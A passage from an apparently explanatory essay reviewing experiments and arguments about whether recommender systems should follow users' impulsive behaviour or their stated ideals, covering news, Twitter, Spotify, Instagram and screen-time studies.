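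The "ideal" recommender also served its target preference better than the "actual" recommender served its own. Among people for whom the two would have picked different articles, the "ideal" pick scored 14.8 points higher than the "actual" pick on ideal preference, while the "actual" pick scored only 4.4 points higher on actual preference. The experiment therefore compared a fairly strong version of the "ideal" recommender with a weak version of the "actual" one.

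Finally, people's ideals were fairly similar. Picking an article for each person raised the average ideal rating by only 3.2 points over giving everyone the article with the highest ideal ratings overall. For actual preferences, personalising added 6.6 points. Much of what the software learned about ideals may therefore be what nearly everyone considers worthwhile, which is closer to a "should" than to a personal aspiration like Ruth's.

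The word "ideally" is also vague. A participant might take it to mean "if I had more time", "if I were a better person" or "if the article turned out to be good". She also gives up nothing by rating a worthy article highly, and she may want to look thoughtful. People often can't explain their preferences, so Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining stated preferences with behavioural data and other signals, such as search queries and how quickly people interact, instead of replacing one flawed measure with another.

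### What happened when people got the recommendations

The main experiment had 6,488 participants. Each rated the 42 articles and then got one recommendation: the predicted "actual" favourite, the predicted "ideal" favourite or a random pick from the ten. Both recommenders beat the random pick on every measure. The two would often have recommended the same article, so Khambatta and colleagues compared them only among the 2,504 participants for whom the recommendations differed. For example, the "ideal" recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the "actual" one a celebrity paternity scandal.

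Participants answered most questions on a seven-point scale. The last column gives each difference in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), calculated from the reported test statistics assuming the two groups were the same size.

| | "Actual" group | "Ideal" group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% | −12 points |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
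| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 | +0.25 |
| Expected it to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 | +0.36 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |
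| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |

Ten of the researchers' 11 preregistered predictions held. The one that failed was that people in the "actual" group would be keener than the others to read similar articles in future.

A difference of 0.37 standard deviations is modest. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the "ideal" group would give the higher "better off" rating about 60 per cent of the time. The "ideal" group's average was still slightly below the middle of the scale, so on average readers did not report a large benefit from the personal finance tips. The effects on payment and future use, which matter most to a company, were the smallest in the table.

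The 40 per cent figure comes from an experiment in which participants had to read either the recommended article or a random one from a set of ten. Three fifths of the "ideal" group chose the random article. On a real platform, they could also have scrolled on or closed the app.

Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. This let the researchers measure reactions among people who would normally have skipped it, but it overstates what the recommendation would do in ordinary use, when most people would skip it. We can make a rough correction by supposing that people read the article only if they choose it, that choosers rate it at their group's average, and that everyone else does something that scores $r$ for time well spent. The averages for the two groups are then

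$$0.40 \times 4.26 + 0.60\,r \quad \text{(ideal)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.52 \times 3.87 + 0.48\,r \quad \text{(actual)}$$

and the "ideal" recommender does better only if $r$ is above about 2.6. For feeling better off, the same calculation favours the "ideal" recommender at every point on the scale. As in the model by Anwar and colleagues, the answer can depend on what people do when they turn a recommendation down.

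### One article, rated straight away

The experiment covered a single session and one recommended article. Participants assumed that each article would take about two minutes to read. They had no time to get bored with worthy articles, learn to ignore them or save money by following their advice. The team selected the ten articles for their gaps between actual and ideal preferences, so the differences would probably be smaller in an ordinary news feed, where many articles match both kinds of preference.

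Every outcome except the choice of article was self-reported. This leaves room for demand effects, in which people give the answers they think the researchers want. A general wish to please can't explain the results, because participants couldn't see what the other groups got and people in the "ideal" group readily admitted to enjoying their article less. But a narrower bias could explain them, since someone who has just read about retirement savings may feel she ought to say it did her good, even if she soon forgets it.

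The researchers could have tested this by giving a fourth group the article with the highest ideal ratings overall. If that article had worked as well as the personalised one, people were probably responding to an article's respectability more than to its match with their own ideals.

### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) used posts from a real feed. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. On average, two or three tweets appeared in both sets. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The study is included here only for comparison with the randomised experiments.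 It is an audit, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to a feed and each person rated tweets from both.

For each tweet, users reported the emotions they thought its author felt, the emotions they felt reading it, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Their answers about emotions led to different conclusions than their answers about what they wanted to see.

The algorithm clearly favoured emotional tweets. Compared with the chronological set, its tweets had angrier authors (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.27). Readers' average anger was still low, at 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.31 for the chronological tweets. The algorithm's tweets also made readers happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, so they were more stirring in general.

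Users were very slightly more satisfied with the algorithm's tweets than with the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological tweets only when the tweets were political, by 0.18 standard deviations. About 30 per cent of timelines contained no political tweets, so many people would rarely have noticed the problem.

The anger therefore doesn't show that users disliked their feeds. But the result is not much of a success for the algorithm either. Milli and colleagues report that, in Twitter's own randomised tests, people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. If the company treats time spent as a sign of what people want, it will overestimate how satisfied they are, particularly with political content.

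### Re-ranking by what users said

The team then built a third timeline from each user's roughly 18 different tweets. They took the ten that she had said she most wanted to see and broke ties at random. They hadn't planned this analysis. In another version, they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other political side. The table gives each timeline's difference from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

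| | Twitter's algorithm | Stated preference | Stated preference, less hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader wants tweets like these | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

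The two new timelines were bound to score well in the last row, because the researchers chose the tweets using the answers that this row measures. The fall in anger and the rise in happiness are more informative, because the ranking didn't use answers about those emotions.

The stated-preference timeline was less partisan than the one chosen by Twitter's algorithm, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed roughly the same. Readers didn't feel significantly better about the other side than they did with Twitter's algorithm.

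This suggests that people's considered wishes are not always more generous than their impulses. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. They suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate. The tie-breaking version is encouraging because it cut hostility a good deal without making users want the tweets any less. It worked because ties were common, since users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

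Both versions selected from a very small pool of tweets, half of them supplied by the engagement algorithm. With thousands of tweets to choose from, a platform might find civil posts by political opponents that users would be glad to see. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated tweets one by one for about half an hour, which is very different from scrolling a feed.

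### Paying people to use less, and letting them set limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied how much people use social media, regardless of what they see there. Their 2020 experiment, summarised in Brookings' *Digital addiction*, involved about 2,000 American adults and focused on six platforms. It had two parts: a temporary payment for using social media less and a tool for limiting one's own future screen time.

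Suppose Ruth spends 60 minutes a day on a social media app, and researchers pay her to cut down for a few weeks. If she drops to 35 minutes, that shows only that she responds to the payments. Her use after the payments stop is more informative. If she goes straight back to 60 minutes, her use doesn't depend on what she did before, but if she settles at 50, part of her earlier use was habit. Allcott and colleagues found that the effects persisted after the payments stopped, and concluded that social media are habit forming.

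The limits test for self-control problems. If Ruth wants to use the app for 45 minutes tomorrow and trusts herself to stop, a limit gives her nothing, because she can simply close the app. She has a reason to set one if she expects that tomorrow evening she will want to go on for longer than she now thinks she should. In the experiment, people who could set limits used social media substantially less. (Some may have set limits out of curiosity or to please the researchers, but a limit that keeps reducing use for weeks is harder to explain that way.)

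The researchers combined these results in an economic model to calculate how much people would use social media if they had no self-control problems. They attribute 31 per cent of use to such problems. This figure depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the experiment. It is a share of use, so it doesn't mean that 31 per cent of people are addicted.

The 31 per cent figure gives a rough sense of scale for the session model of Kleinberg and colleagues. If all of that unwanted use came from overruns and the span were 0.8, as in Ruth's earlier example, moreishness would have to be about 0.69. Moreishness would be lower if some of the unwanted use came from opening the app too often.

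Allcott and colleagues also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form. This weakens the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that a user foresees her own lapses.

The experiment therefore provides good evidence of conflict within users, but the conflict is over how much time they spend on apps. A limit on an app counts every minute the same, whether Ruth is watching a lecture or a thriller. If she is happy with her total viewing and only wants a larger share of it to be lectures, she has no reason to set a limit, and the experiment would record no self-control problem. It would record a large one for a person who likes only one kind of video but watches an hour too much of it every night. Limits on separate apps might show something about the mix, for instance if people restricted one app but not another, but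 they can't show which posts within an app people would rather see.

Staying on social media longer than intended seems to matter a great deal to how people feel afterwards. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) recorded 1,445 social media sessions and asked people how much they regretted them. Regret had a correlation of 0.48 with feeling that they had stayed longer than intended, but only 0.20 with the actual length of the session and −0.18 with how meaningful it had been. People apparently didn't much regret long sessions they had planned. The study wasn't randomised, though, and people who regret a session for some other reason may then decide that it was longer than they had intended.

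Besides saving time, participants in the limits experiment reported being less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

### Changing real feeds for months

Browser extensions now allow researchers to re-rank people's real feeds without the platform's cooperation. The largest such trial is the one that Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feed or to one of five alternatives:

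- The first moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved insults and moral outrage down.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political content with posts that contradict common ideas about Democrats and Republicans.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced posts about political or social issues with ones that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable.
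- "Add News" inserted articles from 95 credible news sources, matched to topics the user was interested in, until they made up as much as 15 per cent of the feed.

The extension sent each person's posts to the researchers' server and back before displaying them. It gave every feed, including the unaltered ones, the same half-second delay, so that a slower page couldn't explain any difference.

The main aim was to reduce hostility between supporters of different parties. Averaged over the five alternatives, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one fell by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. Well-being and knowledge of the news didn't detectably change.

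People reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. They were asked whether they had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen something they thought was bad for the world. The decline came mainly from "Add News" (0.068) and "Challenging Stereotypes" (0.064). Stray and colleagues can't say why, but they suggest that negative news and contrary opinions can be unpleasant, and that both alternatives may have replaced posts that people valued.

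Participants who got the "Add News" feed had slightly worse impressions, even though it matched articles to their interests and many people would say that they ought to follow serious news. But the trial doesn't show that aspirational content disappoints people, because the researchers chose the goals of all five feeds and didn't ask participants whether they wanted more news.

Another reason for caution is that the extension worked only on desktop computers, so people could still see their usual feeds on their phones. Of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey, only 3,739 completed the last, although dropout rates didn't differ noticeably between groups. The measured effects are also very small, and a company might reasonably care more about the lower experience scores than about the extra twenty seconds a day on X.

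An earlier experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), used the same technique for about a week. It showed people more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and measured their emotions as well as their attitudes. Stray and colleagues report that the effect on warmth towards the two parties was 2.1 degrees. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues that switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. It had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions, and none on hostility between parties.

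*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to letting people's values order their feeds. It ranked posts from 141 participants' X feeds by a specified value and showed the result beside X's engagement ranking. Participants were asked to identify which feed reflected the value, and earned a 50-cent bonus if they got all four right. This tests whether people can recognise a value in a feed, but not whether they would want to read that feed every day.

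None of these live trials ranked posts by each user's own stated ideals, so the evidence on ideals comes from brief experiments. The evidence on long-term use comes from feeds whose goals users did not choose themselves.

### What random assignment adds to logs

Assigning people to recommenders at random, like placing items at random on a page, keeps differences in their past behaviour from explaining differences in their reactions. It also produces evidence about choices people would otherwise never make. In the news experiment, a log would have recorded the "actual" recommender's lead of 12 percentage points, but no reactions from people who turned their article down.

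Among participants who had to read the recommended article despite not choosing it, the "ideal" group became keener than the "actual" group to read similar articles, by 0.27 points on the seven-point scale. There was no difference among those who had chosen the article. Khambatta and colleagues hadn't predicted this result, and the statistical evidence for it is borderline. If it holds up, a few nudges towards lectures might give Ruth more of a taste for them, which a recommender that treats her tastes as fixed would not account for.

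A recommender can still adapt to users' behaviour during a randomised experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a randomised campaign that a platform ran to promote a social good. The platform's recommender learned from users' responses and changed the mix of categories in their feeds, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. A trial that stops after one session can't detect this kind of adaptation. The paper also suggests that a brief, well-designed intervention could teach a recommender about preferences it had previously been unable to observe.

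### Whether stated ideals predict later satisfaction

In the news experiment, people felt better off and thought their time was better spent when they read articles that the software predicted would match their stated ideals, but they enjoyed the reading less.

Part of that success may come from asking much the same question twice. "Would you ideally read this?" and "Did reading this make you better off?" both invite a considered judgement, and a person who thinks highly of financial advice will probably answer yes to both. Measures further from the original question, such as willingness to pay and to use the service again, changed much less, and even those recorded only what people said they would do. In the podcast study by Yang and colleagues, starting from stated intentions raised satisfaction only when combined with certain later recommendations.

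A better test would be to contact the same people a month later, ask whether they are still glad they read the article, and check whether anyone who got the finance tips has opened a savings account.

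## How users steer recommendations, and which preference should count

Ruth can try to tell the recommender herself what she would ideally watch, through what she plays and refuses or through the settings and text boxes that platforms now offer.

### Steering by refusing

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models a user whose reflective self controls only whether she starts an item. It calculates how often she must refuse items, and how far ahead she must look, to steer her recommendations. In the paper's example, a user plays music while working. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. When she relaxes later, she may want to hear the singer for hours, which suits the platform too.

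Suppose the listener is Ruth, and that once she starts, she listens to the singer for 10 songs on average and to calm music for 5. If she accepts every offer, the platform gets twice as much listening from the singer and has no reason to offer anything else. To change that, she has to accept the singer less than half the time, so that each offer of the singer leads to fewer than 5 songs on average. If she accepted 60 per cent of the time, she would miss some music she enjoys, and the platform would still get more listening by offering the singer, at 6 songs per offer. She has to refuse more often when the temptation is stronger, so if the singer held her for 20 songs, she would have to accept fewer than a quarter of the offers.

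How well this works depends on the other users. At the start of a session, the platform knows how common each kind of listener is, but not which kind Ruth is today. Suppose it plans only one step ahead, everyone who shares her aim always refuses the singer, and everyone else accepts whatever it recommends. The singer yields 10 songs from everyone else and none from Ruth's group, while calm music yields 5 from anybody. If her group makes up more than half of listeners, the platform does best by opening with calm music, and she gets what she wants without refusing anything. If her group is smaller, the platform opens with the singer and she has to give something up.

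One refusal is then enough in the model, because people who want the singer never refuse, and from the next step on she gets calm music. Let $r_a$ be the value of the singer to her reflective self and $r_b$ the value of calm music. Refusing costs her $r_a$ once and gains her $r_b - r_a$ at every later step. The paper measures her foresight by a horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight she puts on each step relative to the one before. She should refuse if

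$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

Now suppose that the platform adds a small button for showing disinterest, and that pressing it costs her an effort of $c$. The horizon she needs falls to

$$\frac{r_b - (k\,r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a}$$

where $k$ is the limit on how often she can accept the tempting item, here one half. If calm music is worth 5 and the button costs 0.2:

| Value of the singer | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
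|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 steps | 1.4 steps |
| 4 | 5 steps | 3.2 steps |
| 4.5 | 10 steps | 5.9 steps |

The button helps because she can press it to object to the singer and still accept the singer almost half the time. She needs the least foresight when pressing takes no effort, so the effort isn't what makes the button work. People who want the singer have no reason to press it anyway. Steering takes the most foresight when the two kinds of music are almost equally good. Each wrong recommendation then does her little harm, but the harm adds up if she never corrects the platform.

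Steering a real recommender is probably harder than in this model, which assumes that Ruth knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the platform knows exactly how each kind of listener behaves. A real recommender might need dozens of refusals to detect a pattern. Because Ruth's aims can change between sessions, she would also have to show it what she wants again each time she sat down to work.

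### Listeners who adjust their behaviour

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether people adapt to what they believe an algorithm is tracking. They built a music player with buttons to like, dislike and skip, and recruited 750 people online. They analysed 657 of them, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or showed extreme behaviour.

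Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they also gave each person one of three descriptions at random. One said that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, one said the same of listening time, and one gave no information. The songs came at random from the same pool whatever people did, so different songs can't explain differences in behaviour.

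Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time mattered. The group given no information was in between. Promising participants personal recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes per person, 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song and 6.9 other clicks on the player, and it cut the typical listening time per song by nearly a fifth. These listeners apparently gave up some enjoyment to get through more songs and give the software more to learn from. Participants under 35 responded mainly with quick skips, while older ones relied more on likes and other clicks.

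One worry is that telling people "likes matter" is close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told about listening time used the like button less than the group given no information, although their description didn't mention the button, and that nobody mentioned the other clicks. These are good replies, but a promise of personal recommendations might simply make people take the task more seriously. If people were planning ahead, the hints about likes and listening time should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence of this, which they call surprising. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people react to what they think the software tracks than that they plan for a better feed.

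In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described steering the algorithms they use at home. This figure is uncertain because the question gave examples of such behaviour, and because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, whose results varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The answers themselves are more informative. One person hated a Blink-182 song in the study but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others withhold likes from songs they enjoy because they don't want a feed full of them. Some use private browsing or keep several accounts for different moods, manually separating interests that a multi-interest model would separate automatically.

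Because the songs were random, the experiment can't show whether such tactics improve anyone's recommendations. It also didn't study conflict among a user's own preferences. Someone who skips a song to avoid getting many more like it may have consistent tastes but not trust the software to respond to them well.

These tactics make logs harder to interpret. In a theoretical model, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, find that strategic users can help a platform at first by giving it cues it would otherwise miss. But the data they produce under one algorithm don't predict what they would do under another. Suppose Ruth skips thrillers she would enjoy to get more lectures. If the platform later trains a new recommender that treats every skip as dislike, she may stop seeing thrillers altogether. The platform could switch to a signal that users don't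 think about, such as scrolling speed, but users can adjust that too once they find out. The paper suggests offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback, so that people don't have to fake dislikes to get what they want.

### A taste profile in words

In March 2026, Spotify announced a test version of an editable Taste Profile. According to Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization*, listeners can see how the company understands their taste, point out mistakes and ask for more or less of something, and their requests affect what appears on the home page. The Next Web (2026) reported that the test would start with paying subscribers in New Zealand and that Spotify gave no date for a wider release.

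*Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spotify system that writes such profiles for millions of users. It starts from summaries of the artists, tracks, genres, podcasts and audiobooks a person has played over several periods, rather than from raw logs. It also uses what she follows and hides, when in the week she listens, and how often she tries new things or repeats familiar ones. A language model turns these into a text with four fields. Three cover her taste in music, podcasts and audiobooks, and the fourth describes her listening rhythms, such as news podcasts on the way to work.

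The user can also write a note, such as "more jazz". The system checks that the note is relevant and safe, then stores it separately from her observed behaviour so that the language model can distinguish what she said from what it inferred. The note takes effect the next time the system regenerates her profile. This separation matters for someone like Ruth, whose profile could record both that she mostly plays gossip podcasts and that she has asked for history. An embedding made from her plays would reflect only the gossip.

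Recording both what users say they want and what they do doesn't determine which the recommender should follow. Fazelnia and colleagues wrote roughly 50 difficult test cases, including notes that contradict behaviour and accounts that several people share, to see whether the profiles handle such conflicts openly. They conclude that conflicts between stated and observed preferences need explicit policies, so Spotify has to decide how much weight to give a user's note against a year of listening.

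The team tested how well the profiles predict behaviour, alone and in combination with Spotify's usual behavioural embeddings:

| Test | Behaviour only | Profile only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking tracks the user later played (1 is perfect) | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.962 |
| Ranking search results (gain over no user information) | 1.7% | 0.9% | 2.2% |

The text adds a little to the embedding but can't replace it. In another test, a language model ranked five tracks, one of which the user went on to play. It scored 0.656 without a profile, 0.776 with the user's own profile and 0.477 with a stranger's. Random guessing would score about 0.457. The profiles clearly contain information about their owners, and the model ranked tracks worse with a stranger's profile than with none.

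These tests all reward predicting what people do next, so they are a poor guide to whether a profile serves a user's aspirations. If Ruth writes that she wants history but keeps playing gossip, a profile that reflects her note will score worse than one that leaves it out.

To test steering, the researchers added requests such as "more jazz" to people's profiles. The share of the top 20 recommendations that fitted the request rose from 56 to 74 per cent (about 11 tracks to 15). Requests for a situation, such as music for deep focus, shifted the recommendations even more. Adding the request to the existing profile text worked better than having the language model rewrite the whole profile.

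Negative requests backfired. "No electronic music" moved the recommendations towards electronic music, because the phrase's embedding mostly reflects its topic and barely reflects the "no". This failure most affects people who feel that they overindulge, since they are likely to ask for less of something. If Ruth wrote "fewer gossip shows", the system would need to turn her words into a filter or a rule before embedding them. The researchers make a similar point, and note that they measured only shifts in recommendations, not whether listeners were happier.

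### A map of moods

*Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) lets people steer a feed on the social network Bluesky by moving a cursor across a map. Each point on the map, called an attractor, stands for what the user wants in a particular situation, such as light posts for a break or solid sources for work. The software suggests attractors by grouping posts the user has liked, and the user can rearrange the groups. Placing the cursor between two attractors blends their preferences, giving more weight to the nearer one.

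A separate slider controls the user's stable preference, meaning whatever she likes in every situation. Each post gets the score

$$\text{match with the blend} \times (\text{match with stable taste})^{\gamma}$$

where the slider sets $\gamma$ (which has nothing to do with foresight here). Suppose one post matches the blend at 0.9 and her stable taste at 0.5, and another scores 0.8 and 0.9. With the slider at 0, the first post wins by 0.9 to 0.8. With the slider at 1, the second wins by 0.72 to 0.45.

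To find the stable taste, the software takes the embeddings of all the posts she liked and subtracts whatever the attractors already account for. This may remove too much. If every post she likes has the same dry tone, that tone is part of every attractor, so the subtraction removes the preference the slider is supposed to control.

Five researchers in human–computer interaction tried the system for 15 minutes each and then gave interviews. One wanted a niche interest to appear only now and then among casual posts, and found that the map allowed this. Another, who was looking for specific information, preferred to lock onto a single attractor and could barely tell neighbouring positions apart. A third suggested that a like should update only the attractors in use at the time, so that a passing interest during a coffee break wouldn't affect the work feed. That would be a sensible improvement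 for many recommenders. But the study had only five participants, all specialists, and didn't compare the system with an ordinary feed, so it can show only that the idea is worth testing.

The map also separates tastes by occasion but doesn't distinguish impulsive preferences from considered ones. It starts from likes, so a subject that Ruth wishes she followed but never has would be missing until she added it. Even then, she would be using the map at nine in the evening, when she prefers thrillers.

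### What platforms offer, and who uses it

Instagram introduced a control called "Your Algorithm" for its short videos in December 2025. Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) describes it as an AI-written summary of a user's recent interests, such as fitness motivation or skateboarding, with a list of topics. She can boost or mute topics and add new ones. MediaPost's *Instagram Enables More User Control Over Reels Feed* reports that all American users can now use it and can name topics they never want to see. According to Search Engine Land, TikTok's Manage Topics is broader because users choose from general categories such as travel or current affairs.

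The same article quotes Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, who says that the company doesn't always get recommendations right and that people's interests change. She doesn't mention people who wish they didn't like some of what they like, though they could use the control too.

Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists many more options on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. They differ in when the user has to make the decision:

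| When she decides | Examples | Likely use for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| While looking at a post | "Not interested", hiding a post | A cheap signal, but she has to resist the post first |
| In advance, for what she sees | Topics to see more or less of, hidden words, a feed of chosen topics | Lets her choose the mix before temptation arises |
| In advance, for how long she stays | A daily time reminder | May shorten sessions but doesn't change the mix |

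Meta and Spotify don't report in these documents how many people use the controls. A writer for the trade publication Social Media Today predicts, without giving figures, that most people won't use Instagram's, even though they say they want more control. The writer bases this on what happened with earlier privacy and security settings. Brown cites researchers who found that many users see no value in platforms' existing controls, but he says this may not apply to more ambitious tools, such as recommenders that hold a conversation.

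The best figures on how much people use controls come from screen-time limits. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, as Brown reports, 78 per cent of participants set limits that restricted them and kept using them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Participants had joined a study and knew about the tool, so ordinary users would probably use it less. Still, the result is good evidence that people care about controls. A "not interested" button that they have to press a hundred times may attract few users simply because it is tedious.

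### The case for the reflective self

Even when these tools work well, the platform has to decide what to do if Ruth's note asks for history but she keeps playing gossip. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's gains in their session model. Brown argues on philosophical grounds that this self should have priority. Following Frankfurt, he holds that a person makes a desire her own by identifying with it. On this view, Ruth's wish to be someone who follows history is part of who she is, even in months when she never acts on it, and she is not being herself when she gives in to a habit she rejects. Brown thinks current recommenders frustrate such wishes by design, because they learn from signals that barely count as decisions.

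But a second-order desire is still a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should take priority. Ruth could also ask whether she wants to be a person who nags herself about history. The best reply is that a second-order desire has authority when the person has no further conflict about it, not simply because it is second-order. Brown adopts a definition in which authentic choices express commitments that a person "wholeheartedly endorses". If Ruth still endorses her wish after considering her doubts, the platform has good reason to follow it. If she remains torn after thinking it over, a mixture may be the fairest thing to offer her.

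A user's ideals can also leave out something true about her. Brown argues that authenticity requires self-understanding as well as control, citing Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. If Netflix had shown her only what she asked for, she might never have seen them. This is probably the strongest argument for letting behaviour count, because it can reveal a wish that the user hasn't yet recognised.

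It can also mislead her. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her family, but the software chose the posts because of her neighbourhood. Brown considers an explanation such as "people like you watched this" worthless unless the platform explains how they are alike. He suggests that platforms tell users about a pattern they have noticed and ask whether they want more of the same. Companies will go only so far in this direction. Spotify monitors its written profiles for guesses about protected characteristics, which protects users from intrusive mistakes but would also rule out the kind of hint that helped House.

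### Borrowed ideals and respectable answers

A person's ideals may come from other people. Ruth may want to follow history because her friends do, or she may tick "history" because it looks better than "celebrity gossip". A platform that acts on her answer would then serve her friends' taste, or her wish to make a good impression, while treating it as her true preference. The news experiment by Khambatta and colleagues gives this worry some support, since people's ideal choices in it were fairly similar.

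Brown's account contains a good reply to the first half of this objection. He believes that we learn what we want partly from other people. For example, a mother might ask her son, who hopes to be a cancer doctor, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. So an ideal can be Ruth's own even if other people influenced it, provided she still endorses it once she understands where it came from. If she took up history because of a friend and now loves it, the interest is her own.

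A ticked box can't establish this, but a platform could ask better questions. It could ask a user which evening's thriller she would give up for a history lecture, rather than whether she likes history, because she is less likely to answer out of politeness if she has to give something up. It could keep her answers private and ask again after she has watched half a dozen good lectures. If she then says she wants fewer of them, the platform should accept her answer.

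### Pleasure counts too

Another objection is that people tend to undervalue fun when they reflect on what they want. A thriller that absorbs Ruth for two hours after a bad day does her some good, even if she wouldn't include it in a description of her ideal life. Brown himself compares Rosa, who is often in a bad mood but finds deep purpose in working with autistic children, with Jamal, a cheerful banker who occasionally wonders whether his work means anything. Each is happier than the other in some sense. If enjoyment and meaning are separate goods, a recommender that maximises only what people endorse on reflection will sometimes make them worse off.

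Defenders of the reflective self can answer that a person's considered preferences may include pleasure. When Ruth says she wants lectures twice a week and thrillers on the other nights, she has already weighed the two, and she is better placed to do so than an engineer who chooses weights for clicks and surveys.

This works for Ruth because she is reasonable. A user who is stricter with herself might tell the service to remove all entertainment, then spend a month miserably watching lectures on monetary policy. The service should respect her instruction, but it should also consider her misery, which is evidence about her welfare that she didn't have when she wrote the instruction. It could tell her "you finished two of the twenty lectures we showed you" and ask whether she wants to change the mix. Restoring the thrillers just because she clicks on them would bring back the original problem.

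### Correcting people who didn't ask

A platform that shows lectures to a user who keeps choosing thrillers may be acting paternalistically, depending mostly on who set the goal. If the user asked for 30 per cent lectures, the platform is doing what she said. If the platform decided from data about similar people that lectures would be good for her, it is correcting her choices, which is paternalistic.

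Some people argue that no ranking is neutral, because something has to come first on the screen. That is true, so a platform that follows users' clicks isn't merely respecting their wishes. A recommender that learns only from plays favors the preferences users have when they press play over those they have at other times. But the lack of a neutral ranking doesn't justify any particular alternative, least of all one the company chose on its users' behalf.

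Users also have to trust the platform. According to a leaked Facebook strategy document that Brown mentions, the company could work out when young people felt stressed, useless or like a failure. Brown describes the fear that it would use this to target advertising. A company that knows who Ruth wishes she were could similarly sell her expensive courses on the evenings when she feels worst about herself. Brown discusses two arrangements that would rely less on the platform's goodwill. In one, which its supporters call middleware, outside organisations such as a group of universities would rank the feed. In the other, an AI assistant would look for content according to the user's instructions. Both would give the power to somebody else, whom Ruth would also have to trust.

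The hardest case, which can arise even with a trustworthy service, is a conflict between two of Ruth's own instructions. On Sunday she asks for more lectures, and on Tuesday night, when she is tired, she sets their share to zero. If the service obeys the second instruction at once, the first doesn't protect her at the moment it was meant for. If it refuses, it overrules an adult about her own television. A reasonable compromise would be to let her play any thriller she searches for straight away, but delay changes to the standing mix until the next morning, provided that she agreed to the delay when she set it up. The participants who kept their screen-time limits accepted a stricter arrangement. The drawback is that, if the lectures were a mistake, she has to scroll past them for one more evening.
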